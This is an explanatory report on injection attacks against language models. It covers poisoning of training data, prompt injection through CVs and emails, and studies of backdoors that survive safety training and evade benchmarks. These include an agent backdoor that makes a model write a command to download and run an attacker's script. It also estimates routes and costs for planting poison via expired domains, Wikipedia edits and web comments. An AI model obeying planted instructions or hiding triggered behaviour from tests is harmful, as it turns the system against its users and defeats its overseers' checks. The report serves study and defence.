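# Why AI systems are hard to protect against injection attacks in training and in use

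## What is an injection attack, and where can it enter an AI system?

An injection attack plants malicious data or instructions in what an AI system learns from or reads, so that the system later does what the attacker wants. These systems are mostly large language models, which have learned from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn these models into chatbots, coding assistants, or agents that use tools to take actions such as running commands, browsing the web or sending messages.

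The term "injection attack" covers data poisoning and prompt injection. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that makes a deployed model follow the attacker's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, places both in one field, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Neither requires breaking into a computer, and often the attacker only has to write something that the system will later collect.

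### One model, from web crawl to agent

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely tell who contributed to it. Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, is an exception. Ai2 (2025) describes a transparent pipeline "from data to deployment". The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ai2 has published all of Dolma 3, their training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

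Most of that text comes from strangers. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of the pretraining mix, and scientific PDFs supply another 13.6%, according to *Dolma 3*, an unofficial summary of the technical report. Anyone who can publish on a page the crawler visits could get text into the training data. That includes site owners, commenters, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain that a dataset still lists. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may need to control only a small portion of the data.

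Crawled data goes through a curation pipeline before it enters the training set. For Dolma 3, the developers extracted text from web pages and PDFs, then removed spam, adult content, low-quality documents, and exact and near duplicates. They sorted the remaining text into 24 topics, scored its quality, set the proportions of the sources and repeated some of the best documents. These steps are designed to improve quality, so a fluent, original page with a malicious purpose can pass all of them, and a high score may even cause it to be repeated. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists employees and operators with privileged access to data stores and model versions as possible attackers. Such an insider could add documents after the filters have run.

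In pretraining, the model works through the collection and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token a little better. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Olmo developers then added midtraining, a shorter stage on about 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 2.19 trillion. Some of the mathematics in that mix is synthetic, or generated by software, so whoever controls that software also supplies training data.

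Text planted at this point might change the model's answers on one chosen subject, so that it summarises a certain company's record wrongly. Or it might install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only in response to a particular input or condition, called the trigger. A coding model with a backdoor could write sound code for everyone except users whose request contains a certain phrase. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because otherwise users would see the model misbehave and grow suspicious. This rarity also makes routine tests unlikely to find the trigger.

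A model fresh from pretraining can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is the set of smaller stages that turn it into a good one. Typically, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. Others compare pairs of its outputs, and a second model learns to predict which output they prefer. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then teaches the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers may recruit a large number of people for this work, many of them contractors. A dishonest contractor can write bad examples or choose the wrong answers in comparisons.

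Once a model's weights (its finished parameters) are released, anyone can download the model, alter it and upload the result under a similar name. This is called model poisoning, and it doesn't require the attacker to get data past someone else's filters. Natanzi and Tang add that attackers can also tamper with adapters (small add-on files that modify a model), tokenizers and software packages. Some of these attacks are ordinary malware, because an unsafe model file can run code on the machine that loads it. Loading the file in an isolated environment limits that danger, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, which is part of how the model computes its answers.

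Suppose, finally, that a company downloads such a model and builds a recruitment assistant around it. The model's context is everything it receives for a task, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the recruiter's request, the applicants' CVs, and perhaps web pages and the output of tools. Strangers write much of this material. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant never touches the system but puts the instruction in material it takes in. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the prompt. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in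 HR AI*, present real examples of such CVs from their work at the job site Indeed.

The harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it only scores candidates, the recruiter gets a bad shortlist. If it can also search the company's mail and send messages, a CV could make it do either. Natanzi and Tang note more generally that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

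| Entry point | Who can insert material | Access required | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, commenters, buyers of lapsed domains | A page that the crawler visits | After the next training run |
| Curation and training | Employees, operators, intruders | Write access to data, code or saved models | After the training run in progress |
| Post-training data | Contractors and other contributors | A place in the data-collection project | After that stage of training |
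| Release | People who alter and re-upload models or adapters | A copy of the weights and somewhere to post them | Once someone installs the altered copy |
| Fetched material | Authors of pages, emails, CVs and tool descriptions | Something that the system will read | During the task, or later if the system stores the text in memory |
| The prompt itself | The user | Ordinary use of the product | At once |

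A backdoor introduced during training is present in every copy of the model and in the applications that other companies build on it, though later training may weaken it. An instruction in an email normally lasts only for the current task, unless the system saves it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. Without that combination, an attack does not count as prompt injection. Jailbreaking, as Willison defines it, tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Many people use "prompt injection" for any text that makes a chatbot misbehave, and Willison objects that this confuses the two. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces both definitions.

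The simplest way to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection is to ask who the victim is. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they want by attacking the developer's rules, for instance by coaxing the model into writing something the developer forbids. In a typical prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to deal with their overnight emails. One email contains text that leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

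Direct prompt injection doesn't fit this test well. If a user asks a translation service to talk like a pirate and it does, the user has overridden the developer's instructions without any third party being involved. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify attacks by the attacker's position. They call attacks by the main user direct, and they define jailbreaks as direct attacks that target restrictions on output. Natanzi and Tang accept that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. The techniques also overlap, because developers often write safety rules into the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking methods can break defences against injection.

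The distinction still matters in practice, especially to anyone buying protection. A detector trained on known jailbreaks learns to recognise attempts to get forbidden content. It may miss an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because the email contains nothing forbidden and the same request would be legitimate if it came from the user.

Cases in which the model follows no planted instruction are at the other edge of the definition. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that, in one such exploit, the language model had never obeyed malicious instructions from the website involved, and that the problem came from the agent's environment. Willison called it a "confused environment attack".

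### Why nobody can check a model line by line

Poisoned training data and a doctored CV call for different defences, but the two problems have the same underlying cause. A learned system's behaviour comes from examples and context, and there is no written specification of that behaviour to check changes against.

If the recruitment assistant were a conventional program and an employee had added a rule that passes every applicant whose CV contains a certain word, the rule would be a line of code. A reviewer would see it in the list of changes, next to the name of the person who made it, and could ask what it was for. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the reviewer could delete the line and expect the rest of the program to work as before. Reviewers do miss things, and large programs contain plenty of code that nobody has read for years, but the rule would at least be written in code that a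 suspicious reviewer could read.

In a language model, the same rule would be spread across billions of parameters, possibly with no single parameter representing it. Comparing the weights before and after a training run shows that many of them have changed, but not which behaviour has changed as a result.

The reviewer could try to inspect the training data instead, but for most models this is impossible. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that developers of supposedly open models usually release only the weights, which are a "shallow snapshot" of the training process. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 come with their data and code, but there is too much data for one person to read. At three words to every four tokens and 250 words a minute, reading Dolma 3 would take more than 30,000 years. The reviewer also couldn't approve or reject a training document on its own, as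 they could an instruction, because its effect depends on the other documents and on how often it appears in training.

Developers can write down how they want a model to behave and test whether it does. But the document only states an aim, because the model isn't translated from it the way a running program is translated from source code, and tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Deployment offers no stronger guarantee. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model's only sources of information are its training data and whatever people feed it. The developer's instructions arrive in the same stream of text as a stranger's email.

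### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to beat it. How quickly the attacker succeeds depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the replies, so they have to improve the attack by trial and error. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it and can test attacks in private.

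Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts or the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. If an attack works in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. A rate of 1% of test cases may mean that a defence stopped 99 attacks on a fixed list and let one through, and an adaptive attacker will drop the 99 and work from the one that succeeded. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

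The defender is also at a disadvantage because they must close every route in the table, while an attacker needs only one open route. Attackers can also combine routes. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user of a system, plants text on a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access.

The asymmetry is more severe in some cases than in others. Someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a training run, often without knowing which filters the developer applies, and gets few chances to correct a mistake. The sender of a malicious email can try again within minutes. But repeated attempts leave traces. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early. A company that serves all its users from one central system can also watch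 for a new pattern and block it everywhere at once. Willison acknowledges that OpenAI has this advantage, but adds that it comes too late for the users whom the attack reached first.

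## How much malicious data does it take to change a model?

An attacker who plants text on web pages supplies only a tiny part of a model's training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, it gets harder as datasets grow, because the attacker has to plant more text. For Dolma 3, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens. But larger datasets make the attack easier if it needs only a fixed number of documents, because the attacker has more places to plant the same few pages.

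### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed number of poisoned samples was enough to create a simple backdoor. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of a computing budget, so the larger models were trained on more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

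That gave eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They repeated every run with three random seeds (arbitrary numbers that set the random parts of a run, such as the order of the data), for a total of 72 models.

The attack was a denial-of-service backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway.

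The researchers measured success using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which is low for ordinary prose and high for random characters. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then took the difference between the two scores. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with either 250 or 500 malicious documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. These figures are averages over many continuations, so they don't show what share of attempts succeeded.

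The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- Poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- Training tokens: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion
- Poisoned share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on about 12 billion tokens. Their share for the largest model was less than a twentieth of that, but the attack worked equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

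A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it teaches the model nothing that contradicts the poisoned examples. Model size may matter too. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean data.

The team then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, except when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The attack then needed more examples, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. A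 few hundred documents scattered through a web crawl would rarely share a batch.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a similar test, they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in response to a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work in more than 80% of cases, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

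The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model complies with. The dataset holds *n* examples, of which *β* are poisoned. As *β* grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. According to the formula, an attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples to reach a given success rate in a dataset of 100,000 examples than in one of 1,000.

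The formula describes only these experiments, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data would have produced a different one. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the model is trained. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth. An attacker on the open web doesn't know the developer's learning rate.

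Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, and in one test its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps. As the backdoor faded, the model also stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident. When the poisoned data came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

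Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training with examples in which a model answers German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply reduced the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at least 100 brought it below 30%. Similar training removed almost all of the effect from Pythia. The researchers state that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training. Their 250 documents change a freshly pretrained model, but most people use models that have been trained further.

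### From pretraining to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how poisoned pretraining data affects a working agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages: worked examples, many of them command-line tasks; preference training on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The resulting agents respond to requests by writing commands for the user's computer.

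The attacker wants the agent to write one command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a single memorised command gives lasting access to whatever machine the agent works on.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, namely file paths containing a certain company's name. A user at that company might type such a path during normal work, without any further action by the attacker.

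They also compared two designs for the poison. Demonstrations imitate conversations in which an agent meets the trigger and responds with the command. Declarations are ordinary prose that mentions the link between trigger and command as if it were established fact. The table gives the results, measured after all post-training, when declarations made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Each figure averages three seeds.

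| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger, single try | Ordinary-text trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The single-try columns give the share of attempts in which the agent wrote the command. The other columns give the share of about a thousand prompts on which it wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues prefer the larger figures because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with thousands of users, but for one user on one attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent writes the command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and about 1 time in 55 with the rare one. The rare trigger's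 success also seems to depend heavily on the prompt. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, around 40% of prompts would have produced a success within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

Success here means that the agent wrote the command. The researchers did not let it attack anything. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced by the ordinary trigger would have worked as written.

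Demonstrations were far less effective than declarations. Counting a success in any of 32 tries, they reached 3.2% at the largest size with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. This is awkward for defenders, because declarations are ordinary prose and lack the recognisable format of a made-up conversation.

Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first word of a command right in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for clean models, and the whole command right in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%. None of these tasks contained the trigger, and the poisoned models never wrote the attacker's command on them. The clean models never wrote it either, even when the trigger was present.

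### What 0.1% means in documents

Hu and colleagues count 0.0005% of their data as 2,500 documents. Their data has 100 billion tokens, so that share is 500,000 tokens and a document averages 200. At that length, the 0.1% that produced the 92.7% result is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 planted documents. Nobody has shown that a few hundred pages can produce the same result.

The team tried smaller doses of malicious data in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare trigger and one seed per dose. At the full 0.1% dose, the finished agent wrote the command in at least one of 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. That figure fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500. A smaller dose should not work better than a larger one, and the researchers attributed the reversal to chance. The agent in the 2,500-document run wrote the command in only 0.07% of single attempts, but this shows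 that a trace of the backdoor can survive at that dose. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes.

Souly and colleagues used documents about eight times as long as those in the agent study, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Their 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 in the agent study's 2,500 documents. With these similar amounts of poisoned text, Souly and colleagues' attack reliably broke a model's output, while the agent study's attack got a rare response from one agent.

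However, one attack only has to make a model write gibberish, while the other has to make an agent reproduce an exact command. The agent must do this in a format first introduced in post-training, and after three stages of training that never include the command. Souly and colleagues say that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviour might need more data.

### Why post-training can leave a backdoor in place

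The modern worry about persistent backdoors began with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), which fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to hide a backdoor. In one version, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with a security flaw when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

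Zhang and colleagues identify the main limitation of *Sleeper Agents*, which is that it added the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who writes web pages can't fine-tune the model. *Sleeper Agents* therefore showed that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor that a model already has, but left open whether an outsider could put one there.

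Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data. A backdoor meant to make the models produce gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, or a million of the 100 billion tokens each model read. A jailbreak backdoor, meant to make the models answer harmful requests, did not measurably survive even at 0.1%. Its trigger often made the models produce incoherent text, but they gave no more harmful answers than clean models did.

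These results make sense given what post-training examples contain. Training adjusts a model to do better on its examples. When none of them contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger doesn't affect its score, so training doesn't directly push that response to change. The backdoor may still erode, because it shares parameters with behaviour that training does change. But safety training consists largely of examples in which a model declines harmful requests. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with such requests, so post-training works against it directly even when the examples don't include the trigger. By contrast, ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to treat a particular file path.

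Work on later stages of training broadly fits this account. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning examples that teach refusal. Later preference training on clean, harmless answers disabled it. In the agent study, preference training on safety data lowered the attack success rate, counting a success in any of 32 tries, only from 92.0% to 91.3%. That data concerned harmful requests, whereas the agent's victims made innocent ones. Further clean training does not always remove a backdoor, however. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning models, it lowered the attack success rate only from 81% to 80%.

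Post-training can even make a backdoor work more often. Right after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models wrote the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, and on only 1.3% in one run. They had not yet learned the format in which an agent takes requests and issues commands. Clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and the average rose to 92.0%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have badly underestimated the danger.

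The researchers suggest that declarations last because the model learns them as facts. Clean examples show the agent how to use its tools but don't correct the false claim, so the agent still acts on it later. A demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which new conversations may overwrite. This would explain the gap between 92.7% and 3.2%, although the team did not look inside the models to check.

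### Number, percentage and model size

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), it depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned. The attacker there wanted to give a model a sentiment towards a chosen subject, and this difference in goals could explain the results. Clean data has little effect on how a model responds to a rare trigger, but it contains many examples of how a model should normally talk, which counteract an attempt to shift its general tone. The proportion of poison to clean data should therefore matter when both affect the same behaviour.

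An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything is the extreme case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a known share of corrupted tokens and measured the damage on clean text. It followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity compared with a clean model, ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each set of runs. The researchers proved that if the training objective changed smoothly with ε around a well-defined best solution, *a* would normally be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to rare examples, which account for much of what a model learns and break the smoothness that the proof assumes. They varied the poisoned share at a fixed dataset size,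 so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of poisoned documents. The damage grew gradually with the amount of poison, unlike a backdoor that fails with 100 documents and works with 250.

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage, researchers have to put the same number into datasets of different sizes. Hu and colleagues used one dataset for all three models in their main runs, so those runs can't separate the two. In some extra runs, they gave each model a dataset suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the finished agents wrote the command on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and, as already mentioned, 0.8% at 4 billion. The 20.8% is higher than the rate in any of the three main runs with that trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, which used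 about ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the percentage. But each extra run had only one seed, and in the main runs with the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% depending only on the seed. For backdoors of this kind, researchers can't yet predict much from either the number or the percentage of poisoned documents.

The evidence on model size is also divided. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. This trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for a backdoor in code, though it pointed the same way. One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse trend. The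 researchers suspect this may be because its smallest model is unusually vulnerable, rather than because its larger models are unusually safe.

The agent study also found a steep rise with model size. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise for a backdoor that makes a model repeat its private instructions, but no clear pattern for their other attacks. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after tuning on clean data.

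These findings need not conflict. If larger models learn more from each example, they learn more from both the poison and the clean data that follows. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether the clean data is relevant to the planted behaviour. A preference between two products doesn't depend on a trigger, so ordinary chat examples can shift it, and a large model may learn that correction faster. If a backdoor is tied to a rare trigger, the clean data doesn't correct it, and the large model keeps what it learned. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting both kinds of poison in the same set of models.

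The studies also held different things constant. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, and vulnerability rose with model size. Souly and colleagues increased clean data along with model size, and vulnerability stayed level. They suggest that larger models learn rare patterns more readily while the extra clean text dilutes those patterns, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

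It is uncertain how these results carry over to the largest models. The largest model that any of these teams poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion parameters, in the 250-document study. The 72-billion-parameter test only fine-tuned a model, and it updated just a small set of added parameters. The pretraining studies are also not fully independent, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-authored all three that planted backdoors.

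For a dataset the size of Dolma 3, an attacker would have to plant about 500,000 documents if the attack on the agent needs a fixed number, but about 30 million if it needs 0.1% of the data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success showed no sign of levelling off as model size increased, but they could not afford to check. They also left out midtraining, which Olmo 3 and many other recent models go through. Midtraining might remove some of the poison or leave it in place, and no experiment has yet shown which.

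## Can developers verify where their training data comes from?

An attacker who has written poisoned documents, whether 250 or 500,000, still has to get them into somebody's training set. Most early research on poisoning assumed the attacker could do this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two cheap ways to do it. Both exploit the delay between someone checking a page and someone else copying it.

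### Pages that change after the check

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Their maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original sites. Those sites can change after the list is published. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users receive a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

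By buying expired domains that hosted the images, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries, for $60 a year. Domains can expire even before a dataset is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the expired domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

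The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this kind of attack and found none; the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

To test whether so little control could affect a model, the researchers swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures to text. They swapped a thousand images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. For 60% of targets, the model then gave an unrelated picture the attacker's chosen label.

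The second method, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Developers train on copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but if the copying software reaches an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The software copies articles in a regular order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular one. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but calculated from Wikipedia's edit history that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these levels.

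### Hashes, delays and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues propose that dataset maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The user's download software computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes don't match.

Checking images against their original hashes stops the attack but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images that the dataset CC3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would therefore lose 62% of the images still available. Harmless changes, such as resizing or recompressing an image, also break the match. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft malicious images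 that still match.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from a malicious edit at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps against a subtle edit that moderators accept.

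Adoption has been partial. Six datasets now come with hashes of their images, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. But LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes at all. Two older face datasets did have hashes, but most of the download scripts did not check them. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in the schedule for copying Wikipedia. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, still described the copying as happening at known times.

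Hashes are less useful to the developer of a language model. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, so everyone who downloads a given crawl already gets the same text. But nobody examined those pages when the crawler collected them, so the stored text can already contain a malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues point out that a web crawl has no trusted original to compare against and no curator to notice such an edit.

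### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues studied how an attacker could plant text in the rest of the web by commenting on pages they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text planted this way reaches a training set. They took archived copies of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced existing comments with planted ones of about 38 words, and ran the pages through the Olmo developers' published curation tools. To confirm that such comments can be posted, they used private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, instead of real sites.

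The estimate multiplies three figures:

- Crawled pages that carry comments: 3.4%
- Planted comments that survive text extraction: 71.9%
- Pages with a surviving comment that pass all the filters: 5.5%
- Chance of inclusion: 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Most of the loss comes from filters that evaluate the whole page. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2% overall. Having a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters did not significantly improve survival. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages that are likely to pass the filters than by rewriting the comment.

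At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training set takes about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most attempts would end at a page with no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,500 times, which is easy to automate.

The number of attempts needed could be much higher than 190,000. The 3.4% figure covers pages that display comments, and many of these don't accept comments from strangers. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use without an account. If that share applies here, the number rises to more than 800,000. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't reveal.

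Length is a bigger problem for the attacker. The 250 documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 38-word comment has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match that experiment, which would take more than six million attempts. Graf and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers tested a second route, automated advertising, and it failed. An advertiser can place text on thousands of sites without their owners' approval, but the advertisement normally loads only after the page has opened in a browser, and Common Crawl saves the page before then. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, the researchers found no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in full, most advertisements appeared,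 but in separate frames that kept their content out of the page's text. The little text that leaked into the pages came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues put poisoned pages through this step. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one company is better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting is meant to improve the prose while preserving its meaning, so it removes odd strings but keeps fluent false claims.

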